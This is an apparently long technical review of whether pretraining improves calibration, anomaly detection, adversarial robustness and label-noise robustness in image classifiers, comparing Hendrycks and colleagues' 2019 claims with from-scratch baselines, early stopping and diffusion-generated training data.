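# Pretraining as a source of robustness and uncertainty gains in deep classifiers

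## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the measures used

Pretraining means training a neural network on one dataset, usually a large one, before training it on the task of interest. The second stage then starts from weights that already respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, whereas training from scratch starts from random weights. Practitioners pretrain mostly to save time or because they have few examples of their own task. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, claimed that pretrained classifiers also give more accurate confidence estimates and are less affected by faulty data, even where their accuracy is no higher. Testing this claim requires measures besides accuracy, and those measures have faults of their own.

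### Logits, softmax and confidence

A classifier for $K$ classes turns each input into $K$ real numbers, its logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that probability is its confidence. For instance, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the training examples.

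The exponential in the softmax makes confidence sensitive to changes in the logits. For example, raising the top logit from 3 to 4 can raise confidence from 0.84 to 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a mean confidence of 91%. The softmax alone does not make confidence reflect how often the classifier is right, so any such relationship has to come from training or a later correction.

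### Pretrained weights and what one does with them

Reusing a pretrained network usually means replacing its final layer with a new one, because the target task has different classes. Full fine-tuning then updates every weight by training on the target task, normally briefly and in small steps. In their uncertainty experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained networks for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and fine-tuned them on small images for 10, while their from-scratch networks trained on the same images for 100. The fine-tuned networks therefore saw the target data a tenth as often, which is itself a possible cause of any gain.

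Linear probing, the more cautious option, keeps the pretrained weights frozen and trains only a new final layer on the features the network extracts from each image. The choice between linear probing and full fine-tuning can affect accuracy considerably. In one experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues used adversarial images (images with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors) in both stages of training. Accuracy on adversarial images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, was 57.4% after full fine-tuning and 46.6% when only the last layer was changed.

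Pretraining comes in three common kinds. The oldest one commonly used for images is ordinary classification of labelled pictures, nearly always from ImageNet. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) warn in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the name "ImageNet" is ambiguous. Most papers mean ImageNet-1K, a subset with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. The full collection, ImageNet-21K, has about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, so a network pretrained on it is trained on roughly eleven times as many images.

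Self-supervised pretraining uses no human labels. One family of methods makes two altered versions of the same image, by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to produce matching features for both. Meta's DINOv2 belongs largely to this family. Another family, which includes the masked autoencoder (MAE), hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Because neither approach uses classes, the network cannot classify anything until someone adds a classification layer and trains it.

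The third kind learns from images paired with text. OpenAI's CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. Training takes a batch of images with their captions, raises the similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowers the similarity between that image and all the other captions. The result can classify with no target training whatever, which is what "zero-shot" means. One writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", encodes it as a vector $v_k$, encodes the image as $u$, and uses

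$$z_k = s\cdot\cos(u, v_k)$$

as the logits, where $s$ is a scale that CLIP learned in pretraining. One can also throw the text encoder away and fine-tune the image encoder like any other network. That is the route of Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, who fine-tuned the encoders of CLIP, DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP (another image-text model), all of them foundation models, meaning large models pretrained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. So a result "for CLIP" may concern a zero-shot classifier, a linear probe or a fine-tuned network. Their logits come about in different ways, and there is no reason to expect the same calibration from all of them.

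A few target datasets recur:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as truck and ship.
- CIFAR-100 has the same numbers and size of images but 100 classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10, which leaves 500 training images per class.
- Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, 64 pixels square, from 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes.

Anyone who pretrains on ImageNet and tests on Tiny ImageNet has to remove the 200 shared classes from the pretraining data first, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. Otherwise, the pretrained network will have an unfair advantage.

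### Calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of all the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat Y$ the prediction and $\hat P$ the confidence,

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Confidence varies continuously, so a finite test set holds few predictions or none at any exact value of $p$. The usual way round this is to sort the $n$ test predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compare averages. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularised the expected calibration error, or ECE:

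$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf is the mean confidence. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end, so that large gaps weigh more:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

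Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, and each bin holds half of the predictions. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The RMS error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.01, about 0.07. On the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, so results from papers that report different measures can't be compared directly. Neither measure distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence.

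Wide bins can hide calibration error. If 70 of the second hundred in the example were right instead, the classifier would be overconfident by 0.1 in one group and underconfident by 0.1 in the other. With separate bins, the ECE would be 0.10. With both groups in one bin, the mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, so the measured ECE would be zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, given unlimited data, binning can hide error in this way but never add to it. On an ImageNet classifier whose confidences they had already corrected, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

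When test data are limited, though, very fine bins make a well-calibrated classifier look worse than it is, because each bin holds few predictions. Among 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 from a perfectly calibrated classifier, the share that are correct will typically differ from 0.9 by about 0.03 through chance alone, and both measures include that difference as error.

The placement of bin edges also affects the measured calibration error, and may alone explain a difference of half a percentage point between two papers. Guo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into 15 equal intervals. Modern networks give most of their predictions a confidence near 1, so the last few intervals carry most of the weight, a weakness that *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) instead set the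 edges so that each bin held about 100 predictions, and the 2019 pretraining experiments used the same rule.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2$$

The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues note that, for a yes-or-no outcome, the mean squared error is the squared calibration error plus a "sharpness" term, which shrinks as that ability improves. In the first version of the example, scoring only whether each prediction was right gives a mean squared error of 0.205, of which calibration contributes 0.005 and sharpness 0.200. A classifier that answers 0.5 for every picture in an even mix of cats and dogs is useless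 but has a calibration error of zero, so the problem shows up in its Brier score but not in its ECE. However, if a pretrained network has a better Brier score than one trained from scratch, higher accuracy may be the whole reason. The score is informative about calibration only when the networks are about equally accurate, or when it is used alongside a measure that isolates calibration.

### Temperature scaling

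Large networks trained from scratch tend towards overconfidence. Guo and colleagues trace this to the loss: once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by pushing its confidence up. Their remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

With $T=2$, the highest probability for the logits 3, 1 and 0 falls from 0.84 to 0.63. One picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled data, without changing the network. Dividing the logits by a positive $T$ cannot change which one is largest, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same.

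Temperature scaling fits only one number, but it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that passes the logits through a full linear layer, overfitted the held-out data and raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.5%. For two of the paper's datasets, of bird species and car models, the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and these were not well calibrated before scaling either. The bird classifier had an ECE of 9.2%, which scaling cut to 1.9%. This shows that pretraining does not guarantee good calibration, but it does not show whether pretraining helped, because Guo and colleagues did not train a network from scratch on the bird dataset.

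Temperature scaling can fail when the held-out set is small. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the best temperature is unique as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, the cross-entropy keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and scaling drives every confidence to 1. This is most likely for accurate networks with few held-out examples, including many fine-tuned networks. Requiring $T \geq 1$ is a simple safeguard.

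Temperature scaling is also a baseline for judging pretraining's calibration gains, since it takes only a fraction of a second and some labelled examples, far less than pretraining requires. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a general tendency towards over- or underconfidence can mask differences between kinds of model. Temperature scaling removes this tendency, which is another reason to apply it to both models in any comparison. If a calibration gain disappears once each network has its own fitted temperature, the gain was real, but temperature scaling could have achieved it with far less compute.

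### Anomaly scores and AUROC

A classifier's confidence can also help detect inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest method, which uses the negative of the maximum softmax probability as an anomaly score, so that lower confidence gives a higher score. Later methods use the network's internal representations instead. The Mahalanobis score, for example, measures distances between hidden features.

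Researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to evaluate an anomaly score without fixing an alarm threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportion of anomalies in the test set, so AUPR figures from test sets with different proportions are not directly comparable.

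The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures detection but not calibration. The digit classifier that gave random noise a mean confidence of 91%, which is far too high, still reached an AUROC of 90% against that noise because it gave most real digits even higher confidence. An improvement in detection is therefore no evidence of an improvement in calibration, or the reverse.

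### Shifted inputs, new classes and wrong labels

Papers on robustness deal with several kinds of bad data, and the vocabulary does not always keep them apart. Consider a classifier for CIFAR-10.

Under distribution shift, the inputs differ from the training data but still belong to the classes the classifier was trained on. A blurred photograph of a truck, for example, still belongs to one of the ten classes. The classifier should label it correctly, or its confidence should at least fall along with its accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues study shifts such as a new hospital scanner, a different staining protocol for tissue slides, or photographs from another region. The natural measures are accuracy and calibration error on the shifted data, and sometimes effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what the trend among models trained from scratch predicts.

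CIFAR-10 has no class for orchids, so any label a classifier gives an orchid is wrong and accuracy is not meaningful. The classifier should instead flag the image as unfamiliar, and AUROC measures how well its scores separate such images from familiar ones. The term "out-of-distribution" covers both the orchid and a blurred photo of a truck, which does have a class. Mucsányi and colleagues use "out-of-distribution generalization" to mean correct answers on unfamiliar data, while "out-of-distribution detection", in the sense of Hendrycks and Gimpel's benchmarks, means refusing to trust an answer. The two aims can conflict, because a score that flags every blurred truck as an anomaly would be good at telling datasets apart but would make the classifier useless in fog.

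Wrong labels affect the training set, not the test inputs. If an annotator marks a truck as a ship, the network may memorise the mistake and misclassify new images as a result. Experimenters usually create such errors deliberately by replacing a chosen share of the training labels at random, then measure the network's error rate on correctly labelled test images.

The distinction between distribution shift and novelty depends partly on how the classes are defined. CIFAR-10 has a truck class that excludes pickup trucks, while CIFAR-100 has a separate class for them. A common detection test treats CIFAR-100 images as novel to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, so it penalizes the classifier for confidently labeling a pickup as a truck.

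## The claim of 2019 and the from-scratch baselines it must beat

He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) found in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* that an object detector started from random weights does just as well as one pretrained on ImageNet if it trains for long enough. Most computer vision researchers had assumed for years that a detector needed this pretraining to reach a competitive score. The 2019 claim that pretraining improves robustness and uncertainty estimates was a reply to the 2018 finding. How convincing it is depends on how well the from-scratch networks in the comparison were trained.

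### Longer training on COCO

He and colleagues worked with Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with about 118,000 training images and about seven labelled objects per image. They made only two changes to the usual set-up, the first to batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations using statistics from the current batch. Because detectors process large images, each graphics processor held only two at a time, too few for good statistics. Fine-tuned detectors can avoid this problem by keeping their pretraining statistics, which randomly initialized detectors lack. He and colleagues therefore used normalization methods that work with small batches in both detectors.

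The second change was longer training. The standard recipes fine-tuned for 90,000 or 180,000 updates, while He and colleagues trained for up to 540,000, or about 72 epochs. The scores below are average precision (AP) on 5,000 held-out images. AP runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both finding the objects and drawing accurate boxes around them.

| Network and starting weights | 180,000 updates | 270,000 | 360,000 | 450,000 | 540,000 |
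|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, random | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| 50 layers, pretrained | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| 101 layers, random | 38.2 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| 101 layers, pretrained | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 42.2 |

At 180,000 updates, pretraining appears to add about 3.5 points. At 540,000, the from-scratch detectors are slightly ahead, but the margins are too small to mean much. A researcher who stopped at the usual point would have mistaken faster training for a permanent gain from pretraining.

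The from-scratch detector received three times as many updates, which helps offset the ImageNet pretraining it skipped. That pretraining typically means 100 epochs over 1.28 million images, so the pretrained detector had processed about 131 million images in total and the from-scratch detector fewer than 9 million. But COCO images are much larger than ImageNet ones, so both detectors had processed nearly the same number of pixels, roughly 9 trillion each. He and colleagues suspect that pixels are the better measure of how much training a detector needs.

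The result also held with much less target data. With 35,000 COCO images, He and colleagues tuned the training settings for the pretrained detector and reused them for the from-scratch one. Both reached 36.3 AP. With 10,000 images, less than a tenth of the dataset, the pretrained detector reached 26.0 AP after 60,000 updates, and the from-scratch detector reached 25.9 after 220,000.

Below that, training from scratch fell well behind pretraining. With 3,500 images the scores were 16.0 with pretraining and 9.3 without, and with 1,000 images they were 9.9 and 3.5. The from-scratch detector eventually fit those 1,000 images as well as the pretrained one did, so the problem was overfitting. A separate search for better settings raised its score only to 5.4. Training from scratch also did worse on PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset with 15,000 training images but only about two objects in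 each, scoring 77.6 against 82.7 with pretraining.

Asked whether ImageNet pretraining is necessary, He and colleagues answered "No—if we have enough target data (and computation)". *Training Object Detectors From Scratch* (2022) supports this, reporting that detectors built on vision transformers, a newer architecture, can also do about as well without ImageNet pretraining, given more epochs and some design changes. The answer may not hold for pretraining on much larger datasets. The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) cites one study in which pretraining on JFT, a set of 300 million images, improved COCO scores significantly over ImageNet-1K pretraining, and another in which a still larger set of Instagram images helped marginally at best.

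### The reply and its protocol

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika accepted that a network trained from scratch for longer can match the accuracy of a pretrained one, but argued that accuracy is the wrong measure of pretraining's benefits. They also noted that when many training labels are wrong, a from-scratch network that trains for too long memorizes the wrong labels and performs worse.

In all their experiments, they trained a classifier on "Downsampled ImageNet" and then fine-tuned all its weights on the target dataset. Downsampled ImageNet is ImageNet-1K with its images shrunk to 32×32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, or to 64×64 for Tiny ImageNet. For comparison, they trained a network of the same architecture on the target dataset from random weights. The architecture was nearly always a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier. A 40-2 Wide ResNet, for example, has 40 layers and is twice the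 standard width. The adversarial training experiments used a 28-10 because adversarial training benefits from large networks.

The from-scratch networks trained for 100 epochs, with a learning rate (the size of each update) that started at 0.1 in the robustness experiments. Outside the adversarial experiments, they also used dropout, switching off a random 30% of units at each step to reduce overfitting. Fine-tuning in these non-adversarial experiments used no dropout. The length of fine-tuning varied.

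| Experiment | Fine-tuning epochs | Starting learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 5 | 0.001 |
| Wrong labels, no correction method | 10 | 0.001 |
| Wrong labels, with a correction method | 10 | 0.01 |
| Unequal classes | 50 | 0.001 |
| Calibration and detection, CIFAR | 10 | 0.001 |
| Calibration and detection, Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 0.001 |

### What the protocol leaves uncontrolled

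The comparison is meant to show the effect of the starting weights, but several other things change too. In the wrong-label experiment without a correction method, fine-tuning lasts a tenth as long as training from scratch and starts with a learning rate a hundredth as large. Both runs lower the learning rate along the same kind of curve, so with equal batch sizes, the learning rates in fine-tuning add up to about a thousandth of the total in training from scratch. This gives the pretrained network little opportunity to fit the peculiarities of the target data, including its wrong labels.

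A short second stage at a low learning rate might also improve calibration, since it leaves less time for the overconfidence that long training encourages. Training from scratch for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 wouldn't test this, because the network would hardly learn anything. A more useful control would be to fine-tune the pretrained network for 100 epochs at the from-scratch learning rate, with dropout, and see whether its advantage remains. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report such a run.

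Dropout is a smaller worry, and it is hard to guess whether it helps or hurts the from-scratch network. It is supposed to reduce overfitting, so it should if anything help. But it also changes how confident a network learns to be, and a dropout rate that works well for accuracy may not work well for calibration.

The pretrained networks also had more data and more compute. In the calibration and detection experiments, 100 epochs of pretraining showed the network 128 million images, counting repeats, about 26 times the 5 million shown to a from-scratch network on CIFAR. This does not make the experiment wrong, since someone who downloads pretrained weights does not have to run the pretraining. In the COCO comparison, however, the from-scratch detector trained until it had caught up. Hendrycks and colleagues report no from-scratch runs of more than 100 epochs, except in the wrong-label case,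 where they showed that more epochs do harm.

Pretraining sometimes improved accuracy too. In the mildest of the CIFAR-10 experiments with unequal classes, the error rate was 7.2% with pretraining and 15.8% without. The smallest class in that setting kept only 250 of its 5,000 images, so the result is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that pretraining helped on COCO when target data was scarce. It does not fit the argument that pretraining improves robustness while leaving accuracy unchanged.

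For calibration and detection, the paper doesn't report how accurate the networks were on ordinary test images. Neither does its supplement, which lists the ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, gives a stronger adversarial test and breaks the detection results down by dataset. This is a serious gap because accuracy affects calibration error. Suppose two networks both have an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-100, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 75%. The first will have the smaller calibration error even though it is no more cautious. Some of the reported improvement could have come from higher accuracy, but nobody can tell how much without the accuracy figures.

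Hendrycks and colleagues took the premise that pretraining and training from scratch give equal accuracy largely from Kaiming He and colleagues, who had shown it for object detection on large photographs with long training schedules. Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to classifying tiny images with short schedules. In their own results, accuracy on unaltered images was practically equal in the adversarial experiments but far from equal in the experiments with imbalanced classes.

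### Three stronger baselines

The simplest way to improve the comparison is to train the from-scratch network for longer. If the gap closes, pretraining had only saved time, as on COCO. Where long training hurts performance, the baseline should be the version of the network that scores best on held-out data, since the extra epochs would otherwise weaken it.

Another baseline keeps the same target data but improves the from-scratch recipe, which includes the learning-rate schedule, loss, stopping point, regularization, and augmentation (random changes to the training images). This tests whether pretraining did better only because the from-scratch network was badly trained. Ideally, researchers tune both networks equally thoroughly. On the smaller COCO subsets, He and colleagues deliberately favoured the pretrained detector, which makes the from-scratch result there more convincing.

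The remaining baseline is self-supervised pretraining on the target images alone. The network trains in two stages and starts the second from useful weights, but uses no outside images. If this baseline matches ImageNet pretraining, the outside images were unnecessary. If it falls short, the gap could come from the extra images, the human labels that ImageNet pretraining also used in 2019, or both. Separating these effects would require self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet. There is some reason to take self-supervision seriously as a rival, since Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, found that it can improve robustness to adversarial images, wrong labels and common image corruptions.

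Adversarial robustness is a good test case for these baselines because the 2019 paper controlled accuracy best there, and researchers have since spent years improving from-scratch training for it.

### Adversarial pretraining

In the usual test of adversarial robustness on CIFAR, an attacker may alter each colour value by at most $\epsilon = 8/255$ of its range, which is often hard to notice. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ of the classifier $f_\theta$ as large as possible:

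$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random $\delta$, each step moves every colour value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then cuts off whatever exceeds the limit:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Bigl(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

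Adversarial training runs this attack on the training images throughout training and teaches the network to classify the altered versions correctly. With ten attack steps, each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary training gives no protection. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 paper correctly classified 96.0% of clean (unaltered) images and 0.0% of adversarial ones.

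Hendrycks and colleagues used adversarial training in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The pretraining attacks were untargeted, meaning they aimed to cause any misclassification. Pretraining with attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, or with no attacks, did not provide substantial robustness. So the gain does not come from ImageNet features in general, and someone who fine-tunes an ordinary pretrained network should not expect it.

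After five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, the pretrained network's accuracy under a 20-step attack was 57.4% on CIFAR-10, against 45.8% for the from-scratch network. On CIFAR-100 it was 33.5% against 24.3%. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 87.1% and 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and 59.2% and 59.1% on CIFAR-100. Part of the CIFAR-10 advantage remained under a much heavier attack. Using 100 steps and 1,000 random starting points, an outside evaluator reduced the pretrained network's accuracy to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 test images, 7.1 points above the from-scratch network's accuracy under the weaker attack.

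These results supported the reply to He and colleagues better than any others in the paper. Their weakness was the from-scratch network, which had overfitted badly, with 100% adversarial accuracy on its training images and 45.8% on test images.

### Early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed how much this overfitting matters. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the error on adversarial test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end. The error also rose with further training on CIFAR-100, on house-number photographs and on ImageNet, where continuing to train a published network raised it from 62.7% to 85.5%. Longer training therefore reduces robustness here, although it helped the from-scratch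 detectors on COCO.

The remedy is to keep the better network from earlier in training. Rice and colleagues did this with a 28-10 Wide ResNet and no pretraining, and it had 57.7% accuracy (42.3% error) under a 20-step attack. Their own slightly stronger version of the attack lowered the accuracy to 56.8%. The pretrained network of the same architecture had scored 57.4%, so an old technique that takes almost no extra computation gave about the same accuracy as pretraining.

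Rice and colleagues picked the best version of this network by its score on the test set, which biases the result in its favor. The bias is probably small, since a smaller network had an error of 46.7% when they chose this way and 46.9% when they chose using 1,000 training images they had set aside.

An effect like early stopping may also explain the 2019 gain. The pretrained network was fine-tuned for only five epochs at a low learning rate, which left hardly any time for this sort of overfitting, while the network trained from scratch was trained to the end. The evidence fits this explanation but does not establish it. A direct test would be to fine-tune the pretrained network for 100 epochs and see whether it deteriorates too.

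The pretrained network stays slightly ahead under a stronger attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests submitted networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The adversarially pretrained CIFAR-10 network scores 54.92%, and the early-stopped network from Rice and colleagues scores 53.42%, although the latter is a deeper and wider network (a 34-20). Pretraining therefore still had an advantage over early stopping on CIFAR-10, but it was closer to 2 points than to 12.

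Better recipes have since made up that difference too. On RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 results without outside or generated images are about 58%, from 34-10 and 34-20 networks. On CIFAR-100, where early stopping alone had done less, the pretrained network scores 28.42%, and the best recipe without added images reaches 32.52% with a 34-10 network. These networks are larger than the pretrained one, so the comparison is not exact, but size probably accounts for little of the difference. One 2020 recipe gained only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 when it used a 70-16 network instead of a 34-20.

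Self-supervised pretraining without outside data has been tested less thoroughly. *Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning* (2020) has a RobustBench entry at 51.56%, compared with 49.25% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same type of network. But the 51.56% comes from an ensemble of three networks, which alone could account for the difference. Neither figure is much evidence of what this baseline would achieve with a 28-10 Wide ResNet and a modern recipe.

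### Generated images

The largest from-scratch gains came from generating more training images. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures step by step, and it can generate any number of them. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR classifiers on images from a diffusion model that had itself learned only from CIFAR. The model generates an image for a requested class, so each image comes with a label. For their smaller runs, they generated 5 million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the best-scoring fifth of each class. For the larger runs, they used all the generated images.

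The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for 28-10 Wide ResNets, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial ImageNet pretraining, then fine-tuning (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 54.92% (87.11%) | 28.42% (59.23%) |
| From scratch with 1 million generated images, 400 epochs (Wang and colleagues) | 63.35% (91.12%) | 35.65% (68.06%) |
| From scratch, largest gain from generated images (Wang and colleagues) | 67.31% (92.44%) | 38.83% (72.58%) |

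The best CIFAR-10 run used 20 million generated images and 2,400 epochs, and the best CIFAR-100 run used 50 million images and 1,600 epochs. Both beat the pretrained network by more than 10 points and also have higher clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found that the generated images eliminated the overfitting that Rice and colleagues had described.

Image quality matters as much as the number of images. An earlier group needed 100 million images from an older diffusion model to reach about 63% with this architecture, and Wang and colleagues matched that with 1 million images from a better model.

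The 2,400-epoch classifier and the adversarially pretrained one probably took about the same compute to train. Wang and colleagues count every 50,000 images as an epoch, however many they have generated, so the 2,400 epochs come to 120 million image presentations, four out of five of them generated images. If adversarial pretraining lasted 100 epochs, as pretraining did in the calibration experiments, it used 128 million presentations, with images of the same size and the same number of attack steps. The 400-epoch run used only 20 million presentations and was still 8 points ahead on CIFAR-10.

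This leaves out the compute needed to make the images. Generating five million images at about 20 steps each takes about 100 million passes through the diffusion model, which must first be trained. The complaint by He and colleagues that comparisons ignore the compute used for ImageNet pretraining also applies here. For a researcher who can download both pretrained weights and ready-made generated images, fine-tuning for five epochs takes far less compute than training for 2,400.

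On CIFAR, a network trained on generated images can reasonably be counted as trained on the same data, since the diffusion model had no other source of information. The generator turns computation into training examples, so it belongs with the better training recipes. On Tiny ImageNet, the generator's training data made a large difference. Wang and colleagues raised adversarial accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40% with images from a diffusion model trained on Tiny ImageNet alone, and to 31.30% with images from a model trained on the full ImageNet. This suggests that outside images are still valuable on a harder task, though they can be used to train the generator instead of to pretrain the classifier.

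*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, also from 2019, supports the same conclusion. It mixed 500,000 real images into CIFAR-10 training, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier. Its 28-10 network scores 59.53% on RobustBench, almost 5 points above the one pretrained on more than twice as many ImageNet images. The added images came from a collection closer to CIFAR-10, so this is not a clean test of mixing against pretraining. Still, it shows that pretraining was not the best available use of extra data even in 2019.

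### Where adversarial training stands

Bartoldson and colleagues went further with generated data, training a single network on 300 million images with more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was about 74%. They also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of generated data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% accuracy. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the permitted changes sometimes make an image no longer look like its original class. They estimate that reaching that level by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times what their best network used.

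In April 2026, that network still ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, at 73.71%, and no entry there was from 2025 or 2026. The adversarially pretrained network from 2019 ranked 60th. The best 28-10 Wide ResNet scored 67.73%; it was trained from scratch with 20 million generated images and a modified loss. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained network ranked 32nd of 38, and the best 28-10 Wide ResNet scored 39.18%.

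ImageNet pretraining is therefore unnecessary for adversarial robustness on CIFAR, and its 2019 advantage over training from scratch arose mostly because the from-scratch baseline was trained for too long. The 12-point gap between 55% and 67% doesn't show whether pretraining would still improve a modern recipe, because it compares a 2019 method using five epochs of fine-tuning with one that benefits from four more years of improvements in the loss, weight averaging and the supply of images. The leaderboard describes none of its other 28-10 entries as combining ImageNet pretraining with generated data. A fair test would give both networks the same generated images and total compute, and vary only the starting weights.

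*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the internal features of pretrained diffusion models are partly robust to attack. Aligning a classifier's features with them during adversarial training improved results consistently across datasets, beyond what the generated images alone provide.

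## Wrong labels and unequal classes in the training data

Networks trained on wrong labels, like adversarially trained ones, get worse if training goes on for too long. Hendrycks and colleagues used this to argue against the finding that longer training makes pretraining unnecessary. But early stopping closed most of the gap in adversarial robustness, so it might also do so when labels are wrong.

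### Early learning and memorization

A network trained with some wrong labels first learns the pattern in the correct labels and only later memorizes the wrong ones. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after 40% of the labels were flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but later it reproduced their wrong labels.

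Networks fit the correct labels first and the wrong ones later because of the gradient of the cross-entropy. Each image contributes to the weight update in proportion to $p - y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. At the start, this difference is about equally large for all images, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the update. As the network learns, $p$ approaches $y$ for the correctly labelled images and their contribution shrinks. For a truck labelled as a ship, the contribution grows as the network assigns more probability to "truck". The wrong labels eventually dominate the updates, and a large network can fit them one by one. Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier can go through both phases when the inputs have many dimensions.

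Pretraining could help by shortening the phase in which the classifier learns the pattern. If the pretrained features already separate the classes fairly well, a few epochs are enough, and fine-tuning can end before much memorization happens.

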